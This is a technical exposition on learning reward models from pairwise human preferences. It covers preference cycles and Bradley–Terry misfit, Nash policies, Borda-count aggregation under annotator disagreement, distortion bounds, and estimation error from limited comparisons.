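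The weights can decide which response comes out best. Suppose annotators choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. Pooling people with different but individually consistent tastes can produce such a cycle. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a useful fact about the best-fitting reward when the developer draws both responses independently from one distribution. It reproduces each response's average win rate against that distribution. (The proof sets the derivative of the loss with respect to each response's reward to zero.)

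If the three responses are equally common, each has an average win rate of 0.5, counting a comparison with itself as a tie. The fitted rewards are therefore equal, and the model predicts 0.5 for every pair. If the responses come from the reference policy, with probabilities 0.1 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.6 for C, the win rates are 0.44, 0.60 and 0.46. With C's reward set to zero, the best-fitting rewards are −0.08 for A and 0.58 for B. B ranks first because it usually beats C, the most common response. The model predicts that B beats A 66% of the time, but annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time. If the probabilities are instead 0.6 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.3 for C, C ranks first because it usually beats A.

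Munos and colleagues prove more generally that if the best Bradley–Terry fit gets any pair wrong, some other sampling distribution over the same responses would lead to different reward differences, even with unlimited data and the same annotators. Training changes how often the policy produces each response, so a reward fitted to the reference policy's responses can differ from one fitted to the new policy's. A model that takes both responses as input and predicts ω directly avoids this problem with unlimited data, but with limited data its accuracy still depends on what the developer sampled.

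### Sums round a triangle

A simpler test uses log-odds. Let f(y, y′) be the log-odds that y beats y′. If a reward exists, f is a reward difference, and for any three responses the differences cancel:

f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A) = 0.

Conversely, if the sum is zero for every triple, we can fix any response y₀ and define r(y) = f(y, y₀). The condition for y, y′ and y₀ then gives f(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′).

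Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure misfit by squaring the sum and averaging it over prompts and random triples of responses. The result, the *triangle-curl* I, is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. The definition needs finite log-odds, so it excludes pairs on which annotators always agree.

The table compares three sets of preferences. In each case, the developer draws each response with equal probability, so a third of the draws pair a response with itself. *Excess loss* is the best reward's expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor could reach, including one that looks at both responses together.

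| A over B, B over C, A over C | Sum of log-odds | Predictions of the best reward | Excess loss (nats) | I/24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.731, 0.731, 0.881 (the original example) | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | the same | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 (the cycle) | 0.85 + 0.85 + 0.85 = 2.54 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| 0.731, 0.731, 0.731 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 0.665, 0.665, 0.797 | 0.0074 | 0.0093 |

The last row shows that preferences can be transitive and still not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Annotators rank A first, B second and C third, and they prefer A to C at least as reliably as they prefer A to B or B to C. The model would need a reward gap of 1 between A and B and another between B and C. These add up to 2, which would give A a win rate of 0.881 over C rather than 0.73. Annotators would choose this way if they could spot the better response but slipped 27% of the time, however large the difference.

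A nonzero sum doesn't rule out every kind of reward, either. Under Thurstone's normal link, A beats C 89.1% of the time instead of 88.1%, so the log-odds sum to −0.10 even though a single reward generates the choices. A small nonzero sum may mean that the link function is slightly wrong, while a large one may mean that no single score can represent the preferences.

### How much loss the misfit causes

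The last column of the table comes from an upper bound that Wills and colleagues prove. Let s*(x, y) be the average log-odds of y against a random response. For any class of reward models, the best excess loss is at most

(1/8) × (smallest mean squared error in approximating the differences of s*) + I/24.

A larger network can reduce the first term. Wills and colleagues show that ReLU networks can make it as small as desired if s* is smooth enough. The second term depends only on the preferences and on which responses the developer samples. In the last row of the table, s* is 0.67 for A, 0 for B and −0.67 for C. Subtracting the differences between these scores from the log-odds leaves 1/3 on each side of the triangle, a pure cycle that no reward can represent.

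If all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is also at least δ²I/6. For the 0.7 cycle, where I is 1.44, this lower bound is just under 0.022, while the actual excess loss is 0.055. The bound weakens quickly when some preferences are nearly unanimous. With δ = 0.01 it is I/60,000, which is too small to matter even for a severe cycle.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides the excess loss differently. The first part comes from information lost when the reward model's features give different responses the same description. The second comes from the disagreement between the preferences that remain visible and the nearest reward. Richer features reduce the first part but can reveal preference cycles that coarser features hid, so the second may grow.

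They conclude that a reward model's features can be too rich as well as too poor. The decomposition alone doesn't establish this, because a reward model can ignore extra features, so adding them can't raise the lowest achievable loss. In their example, three responses form a cycle in which each is preferred to the next with probability 2/3. The excess loss is 0.038 whether the features make two of the responses look identical or separate all three. Separating them only moves the whole loss from the first part of the decomposition to the second. Where an intermediate number of features worked best in their experiments, the likely causes are limited data, imperfect fitting or the limits their theorems place on the rewards.

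### From excess loss to preference accuracy

Loss in nats is hard to interpret, and a developer may care more about how often the model picks the response that an annotator prefers. Wills and colleagues give a standard inequality that connects the two:

best possible accuracy − model's accuracy ≤ √2 × √(excess loss).

For a single pair with true probability ω and predicted probability q, predicting the less likely winner lowers expected accuracy by at most 2|ω − q|. Pinsker's inequality, a general result about KL divergence, bounds |ω − q| by √(KL/2), so the loss in accuracy is at most √2 × √KL. Averaging over pairs preserves the inequality because the square root is concave.

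For the 0.7 cycle, the bound is 33 percentage points and the actual shortfall is 13. For the last row of the table, the bound is 12 points, but the best reward puts every pair in the right order and loses no accuracy. To guarantee a shortfall below 5 points, a developer would need an excess loss below 0.00125 nats. It's also difficult to know whether a model meets that target, because held-out comparisons measure the total loss, and finding the excess requires an estimate of how noisy the annotators are.

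Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove an apparently opposite result, that for a broad set of model classes, reaching the lowest loss in the class guarantees nothing about accuracy. Their construction uses a single pair of near-synonyms. One is clearly preferred, but no model in the class can score the two more than a tiny amount apart. A model that scores them equally therefore has almost the lowest loss in its class, but it is wrong every time under Mohri and Zhong's tie-breaking rule.

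The two results are compatible because Mohri and Zhong compare the model's loss with that of others in its class, while Wills and colleagues compare it with that of the best predictor of any kind. Relative to the best predictor, the model in the construction has an excess loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats, so the bound is 118 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. A training loss that has stopped falling may show that a model is near the best of its class, but that alone doesn't ensure good accuracy.

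When DPO fits the policy directly, even perfect accuracy does not show that the policy produces better responses more often. A pair counts as correct if training raised the probability of the better response relative to that of the worse one. If the probability of A, the best response, falls from 0.1 to 0.05 while that of C falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the ratio of A to C rises from 1/6 to 1/4. The pair counts as correct, although the policy now produces A half as often.

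### Testing real comparisons

Wills and colleagues leave the estimation of triangle-curl from data to future work, but statisticians have related tests. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) study comparisons that record a numerical margin, such as the points difference in a game. They fit a score to each item, square the gap between the observed and fitted margin for each pair, weight it by how many times the pair was compared, and add up the results. A total too large to be due to chance means no set of scores fits. Singh and Davidov apply the tests to American professional basketball and find persistent cycles among the teams. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a test for data that record only the winner.

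Singh and Davidov also prove that their test statistic is always zero if the comparison graph contains no closed loops. The tests can detect a misfit only if the data include all three comparisons for some inconsistent triple.

Ordinary preference data can't test whether a single score represents the preferences. As *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* points out, developers typically compare each response only once, so the data contain no three responses that were all compared with one another. A model that can give each response any score could match any set of preference probabilities for those pairs. The InstructGPT rankings do include three or more responses, but one person's ranking can't contain a cycle, even if that person's choices would have formed one had they seen the pairs separately.

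A developer who wants to test the model therefore has to collect data for the purpose. One way is to take a few prompts with three responses each and have many annotators judge every pair separately. By the usual large-sample approximation, about 120 judgements of each pair, or 360 for the triple, would give an 80% chance of detecting a log-odds sum of 1 at the 5% significance level. For the 0.7 cycle, fewer than 20 per pair would be enough. Repeated judgements by the same person are less informative because they aren't independent.

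Another design spreads the comparisons over many triples and counts how many form cycles. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to language models' choices between films. It compares the share of triples that form cycles with two simulated baselines, one generated by coin flips and the other by the fitted Bradley–Terry model. Both simulations use the same pairs and numbers of comparisons as the real data. The paper also fits the Bradley–Terry model to four-fifths of the pairs and uses it to predict the choices in the rest.

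The observed cycle rate has to be compared with the rate Bradley–Terry predicts, because cycles can appear even when the model holds exactly. In the original three-response example, comparing each pair once produces a cycle 12.7% of the time. Counting cycles is also a weak test when preferences follow a consistent ordering but no reward fits their probabilities. If the higher-ranked response wins with probability 0.731 in all three pairs, comparing each pair once produces a cycle 19.7% of the time, close to the 17.9% predicted by the best-fitting reward.

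Direct tests on people judging chat responses are scarce. Dong and colleagues come closest, using datasets of human tastes in jokes (Jester) and sushi (Sushi), and of votes on chatbot answers (MT-Bench). They extracted features with two pretrained text encoders and found that the mismatch between the preferences visible through these features and the nearest reward grew as the features became finer. This suggests that the pooled judgements contain structure that no single score can represent. But this measurement depends on the chosen features, so it can't replace repeated judgements of the same three responses.

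### Choosing a policy without a reward

If a single score fits the preferences poorly, one option is to keep the reward and add a term for what it leaves out. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* splits the log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic remainder, and shows that the Bradley–Terry fit is approximately the first part. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes a preference model that learns both parts.

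With or without such a split, a model of pairwise preferences doesn't define a best policy by itself. Munos and colleagues propose the *Nash policy*, which has the highest guaranteed win rate against any rival:

π* = argmax over π of the minimum over π′ of P(a response from π beats one from π′).

No policy can guarantee a win rate above 50% against every rival, because the rival could be an identical policy. A classical theorem of game theory shows that some policy does guarantee 50%. Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy always chooses A in the original example and chooses each response with probability 1/3 in the 0.7 cycle.

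The Nash policy is also less sensitive than reward maximisation to small changes in a cycle. If A's win rate over B falls from 0.70 to 0.69, the Nash policy moves to probabilities of 0.339 for A, 0.339 for B and 0.322 for C. A policy that maximised the fitted reward under equal sampling would always answer B at a win rate of 0.69 and always answer A at 0.71. The difference is smaller in ordinary preference training, because the KL penalty keeps the policy near π_ref when the rewards are almost equal.

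Munos and colleagues prove that there is exactly one Nash policy when a KL penalty applies to both players. They also give an algorithm for approximating it. After T steps, the KL divergence between the algorithm's policy and the Nash policy is at most 8/[β²(T + 1)], if each response's probability can vary freely. At β = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.1 nats after about 8,000 steps.

The Nash target can differ from reward maximisation even when the Bradley–Terry model holds. In one example, three responses have rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must produce the first twice as often as the second. Using only the first two responses gives an expected reward of 0.73, against 0.69 for always giving the third, but the third wins 50.5% of comparisons with that mixture. By contrast, *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* measures success in log-odds instead of win probability,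 and with that payoff the penalised Nash policy equals the reward-based one whenever the Bradley–Terry model holds. The same paper criticises the Nash target as pessimistic because it is chosen to do well against the worst possible rival, which need not exist when people use a chatbot.

The experimental evidence doesn't settle which target is better. Munos and colleagues trained summarisation models both ways and had a large language model, PaLM 2, judge the results. Their main algorithm's summaries beat those of the reward-based model between 28% and 60% of the time, depending on one setting of the algorithm. They caution that the comparison isn't fair, because one method relied on a learned preference model and the other on a learned reward model, and the two may have differed in quality.

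## What disagreement between annotators leaves undetermined

When annotators compare only two responses, some reward always fits their choices. If 51% of people choose X over Y, a reward difference of log(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04, reproduces that figure. But the same difference could describe a population in which everyone is almost indifferent, or one split almost evenly between people with firm, opposite views. A developer might want to treat these populations very differently, but ordinary preference data don't distinguish them.

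### What a pooled reward measures

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses *hidden context* to mean anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is the usual example, because developers pool everyone's comparisons. The paper proves that a reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting score equal to a response's average probability of beating the other responses.

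The proof needs only one step beyond a fact from the previous section, that the best-fitting reward reproduces each response's average win rate. Under the fitted model, a response with reward t has an average win rate of

f(t) = average of σ(t − r(z)) over the sampled responses z.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that f always increases with t, so the response with the higher win rate must have the higher reward. This assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the result to DPO.

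Borda count can differ sharply from average utility. In this example, 51% of people slightly prefer X and 49% strongly prefer Y.

| | Utility for 51% of people | Utility for 49% of people | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0 | 0.306 |
| Y | 0.5 | 1 | 0.745 |

If everyone always chooses the response they value more, X wins 51% of comparisons and gets the higher reward, even though Y is worth more than twice as much on average. The choices would be the same if the 51% felt strongly and the 49% barely cared. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank responses by average utility from such data. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback slightly improves the chatbot for them but hides essential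 information from the students who need it.

Noise in individual choices provides some of the missing information about how strongly people prefer each option. If each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities and a noise level T of 1, the 51% who prefer X choose almost at random, while the 49% who prefer Y choose it fairly reliably. X then wins only 40% of comparisons, so Y gets the higher reward. X gets the higher reward only if T is below about 0.026.

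However, noise doesn't solve the problem in general, because the logistic function flattens out for large differences. Suppose X is better than Y by 4 for half the population and worse by 2 for the other half. The average difference is 1, but X wins 55% of comparisons and the fitted difference is only 0.20. A population in which everyone has a difference of 0.20 would produce the same data. Halpern and colleagues note that such pairs of populations exist for every nonlinear link function.

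Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the pooled reward does rank responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for each response. Polarising responses violate this condition because people disagree about them more than about others.

### How other responses affect the ranking

Borda count can rank the wrong response first even when a majority prefers the response with higher average utility in every pair. Suppose responses X, Y and Z have utilities 1, 0.1 and 0 for 51% of people, and 0, 0.2 and 0.1 for the other 49%. X has the highest average utility and wins 51% of its comparisons with each of the others. But Y wins 49% of its comparisons with X and all of its comparisons with Z, so its average win rate is 74.5% and it gets the highest reward.

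Z is nobody's favourite, but its share of the responses that the developer samples determines the result. Y ranks first whenever that share exceeds 2%. Near-copies of Z count towards the share, and language models readily produce many paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-copies, and describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. The remedy depends on how the developer measures similarity.

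Annotators can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 51% falsely reported that they preferred Z to Y, Y's average win rate would fall to 49% and X would come first. Halpern and colleagues say many developers replace each pair's votes with the majority choice before fitting. This applies a different voting rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win and would also put X first in this example.

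Restricting the reward model can also make it violate a unanimous preference, such as that for Y over Z, which an unrestricted reward always respects. A linear reward on fixed features, for example, has to fit all the comparisons with the same weights, so the best fit may rank a unanimous pair in the wrong order because this improves the fit to other pairs.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context using a dataset in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. On prompts written to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, a reward model trained on the helpfulness data scored an unsafe response above a safe one 52.4% of the time. The rate was 3.7% for a model trained on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for a model trained on both, with nothing in the combined data to show which standard an annotator had applied.

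They then trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. The share of variation in scores explained by the response itself fell from 0.89 and 0.77 on the separate datasets to 0.53 on the combined one, correctly indicating hidden context. Ranking responses pessimistically, by the bottom 1% of the predicted distribution, cut one such model's unsafe rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing its accuracy on helpfulness. This helps when annotators disagree about safety, but it would also penalise a harmless response that some people love and others dislike.

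### Three explanations for an even split

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask what the choices reveal without assuming any reward or link function. For a given pair of responses, they suppose that an annotator's underlying answer is +1 (prefers the first), −1 (prefers the second) or 0 (no preference, or unwilling to choose). If the form demands a choice, an annotator whose answer is 0 flips a fair coin. Each annotator z has a stable average answer m(z) and a probability a(z) of answering 0. Three quantities then describe the population:

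- μ, the average of m(z), is the overall direction of preference.
- τ, the variance of m(z) between annotators, is lasting disagreement.
- α, the average of a(z), is the share of answers that express no preference.

With one forced choice from each anonymous annotator, the first response wins with probability (1 + μ)/2. Unlimited data therefore fix μ, but they say nothing more about τ and α than that

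0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

An annotator who answers 0 with probability a(z) has an average answer within 1 − a(z) of zero. Averaging this bound gives the limit on α. The limit on τ follows because m(z)² is no larger than |m(z)|, and the average of m(z)² is τ + μ². Saravanan and colleagues show that each point in the region matches some population, so no analysis of the same data could narrow the region.

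For a 50:50 split, μ is 0 and the region is as large as it can be. Its three corners are very different populations.

| Population | τ | α | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same weak or noisy preference and chooses either response half the time | 0 | 0 | Average out the noise |
| Half always prefer the first response and half always prefer the second | 1 | 0 | Personalise |
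| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | Ask a better question, or let the model abstain |

If two populations produce the same anonymous forced choices, any test that uses only those choices must be wrong at least half the time for one of them. The ambiguity shrinks slowly as the split becomes more lopsided. In the running example, annotators choose A over B 73.1% of the time, which gives a μ of 0.46. Every annotator might choose A with that probability, or 73.1% might always choose A and the rest always B, or 46.2% might prefer A and the other 53.8% have no preference.

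### Repeat questions and an abstain option

Asking the same annotator twice about the same pair recovers τ. Once we fix the annotator, the two answers are independent and each has mean m(z), so the average of their product over the population is the average of m(z)². Subtracting μ² leaves the variance of m(z):

τ = (average product of the two answers) − μ².

Equivalently, τ is twice the difference between how often two different annotators disagree and how often one annotator contradicts their own earlier answer. If two annotators disagree 50% of the time and one annotator contradicts their own answer 10% of the time, τ is 0.8. If both rates are 50%, τ is 0 and there is no lasting disagreement.

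Repeating a comparison with the same annotator doesn't identify α, the share of annotators with no preference, because annotators with no preference and those with a noisy one both contradict themselves half the time. An abstain option does identify α, since it equals the share of annotators who abstain, but the option can't by itself separate lasting disagreement from noise. Estimating α, lasting disagreement and noise requires both repeated comparisons and an abstain option.

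Both measurements depend on how annotators behave. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which would make noise look like lasting disagreement, so the repeated question should come after a delay and among other questions. Some people may also use an abstain option to avoid effort. A large τ shows only that differences between people persist. Those differences can come from a stable misunderstanding of the instructions, and Saravanan and colleagues don't claim that all of them reflect values worth preserving.

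They also derive sample sizes for choosing correctly between averaging, personalising and asking again. The rule compares the estimated τ and α with two thresholds. Let Γ be the smallest distance between a true value and its threshold, N the number of response pairs under study and δ the acceptable chance of any error. It is enough to collect, for each pair,

- (32/Γ²) log(6N/δ) repeated answers, each consisting of two judgements;
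- (128/Γ²) log(6N/δ) anonymous forced choices;
- (2/Γ²) log(6N/δ) judgements with an abstain option.

For one pair with Γ = 0.13 and δ = 0.05, that means about 9,100 repeats, 36,300 forced choices and 570 judgements with an abstain option. These counts come from worst-case guarantees and far exceed what a rough estimate needs. For an even split with plenty of forced choices, 400 repeats give τ a standard error of about 0.05. A developer who wants only the average τ across a dataset can spread the judgements over many pairs. With 1,000 pairs, two annotators per pair and one of them asked twice, the standard error of that average is below 0.05.

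Saravanan and colleagues simulated three kinds of population, one for each action, with thresholds of 0.15 and the same set of values of μ. They used 512 forced choices per pair and between 2 and 64 repeats and abstain-enabled judgements. A rule based on forced choices alone did little better than chance. Adding repeats allowed the rule to identify the cases for personalising, and adding the abstain option allowed it to identify those for asking again, but it needed both to identify all three kinds reliably. The simulated annotators obeyed the theory's assumptions, so the test supports the estimators but doesn't show how real people would respond to repeats or an abstain option.

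### Binary and ternary feedback

Chidambaram and colleagues (2025) study DPO when annotators belong to unobserved groups with different preferences. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they argue that binary comparisons can be insufficient to separate the groups, and that this is a reason to collect ternary feedback, meaning each annotator's preferences over three responses.

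Even when annotators answer without noise, one comparison per person can't distinguish some populations with different preferences. In one population, half the people rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. In another, all six orders are equally common. Every pair splits 50:50 in both populations. But everyone in the first who prefers X to Y also prefers Y to Z, while only a third of those who prefer X to Y in the second do. Asking each person to compare both X with Y and Y with Z is therefore enough to tell the populations apart.

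Halpern and colleagues give a general result for a model in which each person's reward is linear in known features. If each annotator makes only one comparison, no number of annotators is enough to determine which of two responses is better under an objective that favours broad approval over polarisation. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator identify the whole distribution of types. A developer could then optimise average utility or a more egalitarian objective, such as the product of everyone's utilities. The distribution doesn't determine a new user's type, so personalising would still require information about that user.

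### How much average utility the ambiguity can cost

Failing to identify average utility might matter little if training still produced a policy that was close to the best. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss by *distortion*:

distortion = (highest average utility of any permitted policy) / (average utility of the trained policy),

in the worst case over populations and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that training may achieve only half of what was possible.

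They assume that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same noise level T. A larger k = 1/T means more reliable choices. The developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from a fixed data distribution that gives every response nonzero probability. The trained policy must stay within a set KL divergence of the reference policy, and they prove that this limit is equivalent to the usual KL penalty.

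Their first result applies to every training method if each user supplies one comparison. With enough possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(k) = k / (4σ(k) − 2),

which is close to k/2 when k is large. For an example with k = 10, suppose 4.8% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value it at 0 and all others at 0.01. Every pair then splits 50:50, so the data give no clue which response is special. Its average utility is 0.048, about five times that of any other.

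The Nash policy, which has the highest guaranteed win rate against any rival, achieves exactly this bound. The proof uses the fact that the logistic curve lies between two straight lines over the permitted range. For a response worth u and a rival worth v to the same user,

P(response beats rival) − 1/2 ≤ k(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(k) − 1/2)/k.

The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over users and responses then shows that a quarter of the Nash policy's average utility is at least ℓ times the best policy's. The distortion is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D(k).

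Reward-based training does worse. Without a KL limit, it selects the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues have to apply the inequality twice in this case, which gives an upper bound of D(k)².

| k | How often a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | D(k): lower limit for any method, achieved by the Nash policy | Upper bound for reward-based training without a KL limit |
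|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large k, the distortion of reward-based training can reach at least about k, roughly twice that of the Nash policy. These figures are all worst cases, and a population that mostly agrees would lose much less.

### The dispute over exponential loss

Gölz and colleagues prove that, with a KL limit, the distortion of reward-based training can grow exponentially in k. DPO has the same problem because it is equivalent to reward-based training in their setting. Their proof uses three responses, and the following numbers satisfy its conditions for k = 10.

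| Response | Utility for 4,999 users in 5,000 | Utility for 1 user in 5,000 | Average utility | Win rate against F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.022% |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.025% |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 | – |

F is by far the best, and D and E almost always lose to it. E loses slightly less often because a few users are enthusiastic about it. If F appears in the data 25,000 times as often as D or E, nearly all the evidence about D and E comes from comparisons with F. The fitted reward therefore places E just above D, although most users prefer D to E.

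That error would do no harm if the policy could produce F. But suppose the reference policy splits its probability between D and E and gives F only a tiny share. A KL limit of log 2 lets the policy move almost entirely to D or to E, but it can still produce F only very rarely. Reward-based training moves it to E, whose average utility is 1/500 of D's.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces this loss to the mismatch between the data distribution and the reference policy. The paper analyses reward-based training with clipping, which keeps the learned rewards within a fixed range. Let B be an upper bound on the log of the ratio of the probabilities that the two distributions give to a response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, and in what the paper calls a representative regime of KL regularisation, the distortion is proportional to kB, apart from logarithmic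 factors. If the distributions match, the distortion is at most a constant times k, which is the best possible growth rate.

In the three-response example, F dominates the data but the reference policy rarely produces it, so B grows without limit as F's probability under that policy shrinks. The bound therefore allows the very large loss that Gölz and colleagues found. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

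The theorems are consistent with each other. Gölz and colleagues noted that their example relied on a mismatch and left the matched case open, and Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. Both analyses imply that some loss is unavoidable and that it can grow in proportion to k even with matched distributions. The practical disagreement is about how much to worry about reward-based training. The Nash policy's guarantee holds however large the mismatch is, while the reassuring result for reward-based training depends on the mismatch being small.

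A developer can do that by sampling the compared responses from the reference policy. Preference data that somebody else collected from other models may not meet this condition. If both models are available, the developer can calculate the log-ratio for each response in the data, but B covers all possible responses, so the largest ratio in a sample may be smaller than B.

### Different policies for different groups

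The distortion results compare the trained policy with the best single policy for everyone, and even that policy can serve some users badly. In the 51/49 example, always answering Y gives an average utility of 0.745. If the developer knew which group each user belonged to, giving each user their preferred answer would raise the average to 0.796.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns one policy whose answers depend on which groups a user is known to belong to. The groups may overlap. With one comparison per user and enough data, the policy's distortion is at most D(k) in every group at once. If the members of a group share a favourite response that the KL limit permits, the group's distortion approaches 1. The number of comparisons needed grows logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse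 proportion to the share of users in the smallest group.

They tested the method by simulating one noiseless comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08 for their method, 1.28 for a single Nash policy, and 1.12 for an untrained policy that chose among the coffees at random. Training a single policy raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups.

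## Estimating the reward from a limited number of comparisons

Most of the results so far assume unlimited data. In practice a developer pays for every judgement, so it matters how much each one reveals about the reward and which pairs are worth labelling.

### How much one comparison tells

Suppose the reward gap between two responses is g, so the better one wins with probability p = σ(g). A comparison adds log p or log(1 − p) to the log-likelihood, depending on which response wins. Either way, the curvature with respect to g is p(1 − p), which is the *Fisher information* of the comparison. With n independent comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is approximately 1/√(n p(1 − p)).

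| True gap | Better response wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 509 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 952 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 5,662 |

In the running example, 100 comparisons of A with B estimate a true gap of 1 with a standard error of about 0.23. An interval of two standard errors either side of 1 runs from about 0.55 to 1.45, which corresponds to a win rate for A of between 63% and 81%.

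A large gap can sometimes be estimated more precisely in two steps, using the same total number of comparisons. If A is 4 above C and B lies halfway between them, 100 direct comparisons of A with C give a standard error of 0.75, while 50 comparisons of A with B and 50 of B with C give 0.62. The two-step estimate is more precise once the gap exceeds about 3.3. In the original example, where A is only 2 above C, direct comparison gives the smaller standard error (0.31 against 0.45).

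The choice of pairs matters for small gaps too. If the developer draws pairs from the reference policy and discards pairs of identical responses, 540 comparisons contain about 60 of A with B, 120 of A with C and 360 of B with C. The standard error is then 0.11 for the gap between B and C, but 0.21 for the gap between A and either of them. Splitting the same 540 labels equally between A–B and B–C gives standard errors of 0.14 for those two gaps and 0.19 for A–C. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove upper and lower bounds on the error of any estimator that match up to constants. Both bounds depend on the eigenvalues of the comparison graph's *Laplacian*, a matrix that records how often annotators compare each pair.

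These calculations give every response its own reward, but a reward model shares weights across responses, which changes which pairs are informative. For a linear reward with feature difference Δ, a comparison's information about the weights is p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025, *Reviving The Classics*). Two near-identical responses have the highest possible p(1 − p), but their Δ is almost zero, so comparing them gives almost no information about the weights. With one feature of weight 1, the reward gap g equals the feature difference, and the information is g²p(1 − p). This is 0.06 at a gap of 0.5, peaks at 0.44 at a gap of 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time, and falls to 0.28 at a gap of 4.

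### The error bound for linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, turn this reasoning into a guarantee. They assume that the true reward is θ*·φ(x,y), with d known features and bounded weights, and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Let θ̂ be the maximum-likelihood estimate from n comparisons and Σ the average of ΔΔᵀ over the data. If the compared pairs cover every direction in which the reward can vary, then with probability at least 1 − δ

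‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ (C/γ) √[(d + log(1/δ))/n],

where C is a constant and γ is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take given the bounds on the weights and features. If some directions are missing from the data, a small regularising term enters both sides.

The proof has three steps. First, the average loss has curvature of at least γ in this norm. Second, its slope at the true weights θ* would be zero with unlimited data, but with n comparisons it is random noise of size about √(d/n). Third, the loss at θ̂ is no higher than at θ*, so the distance between them is at most roughly the size of the noise divided by γ.

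The error therefore falls with the square root of the sample size and grows with the square root of the number of features. The range of rewards matters far more, because γ shrinks exponentially as the largest possible gap grows. Raising that gap from 2 to 4 multiplies 1/γ by about 6 and the number of comparisons needed for the same bound by about 35. The bound can be very loose because it assumes that every comparison is the least informative one possible. With 4,096 features, 100,000 comparisons and a largest gap of 4, it is about 11 times C, which is too large to be useful when rewards differ by at most 4. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) analyses a method that chooses its own comparisons and obtains a bound that grows only with √(1/γ), which Das and colleagues believe is the best possible.

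Neural reward models are harder to analyse. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues' bound contains a term that doesn't shrink as the number of comparisons, n, grows. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes that term if the parameters lie in a small enough region and the differences in the reward's gradient between compared responses span every parameter direction. A network with more parameters than comparisons can't meet the second condition, since n comparisons span at most n directions. The theory therefore fits best when the developer freezes the network and trains only its last layer.

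### An error that the norm hides

The norm in the bound has a simple meaning. Its square is

‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_Σ = (1/n) Σ [(θ̂ − θ*)·Δᵢ]²,

the average squared error in the reward difference over the pairs that annotators compared. A pair that appears once in a thousand records counts for a thousandth of it. If the model has every gap between B and C right but is wrong by 3 about A, and A appears in one record out of 1,000, the error in this norm is only 0.09. A policy that searches for the highest learned reward may nonetheless pick exactly the response with the large error.

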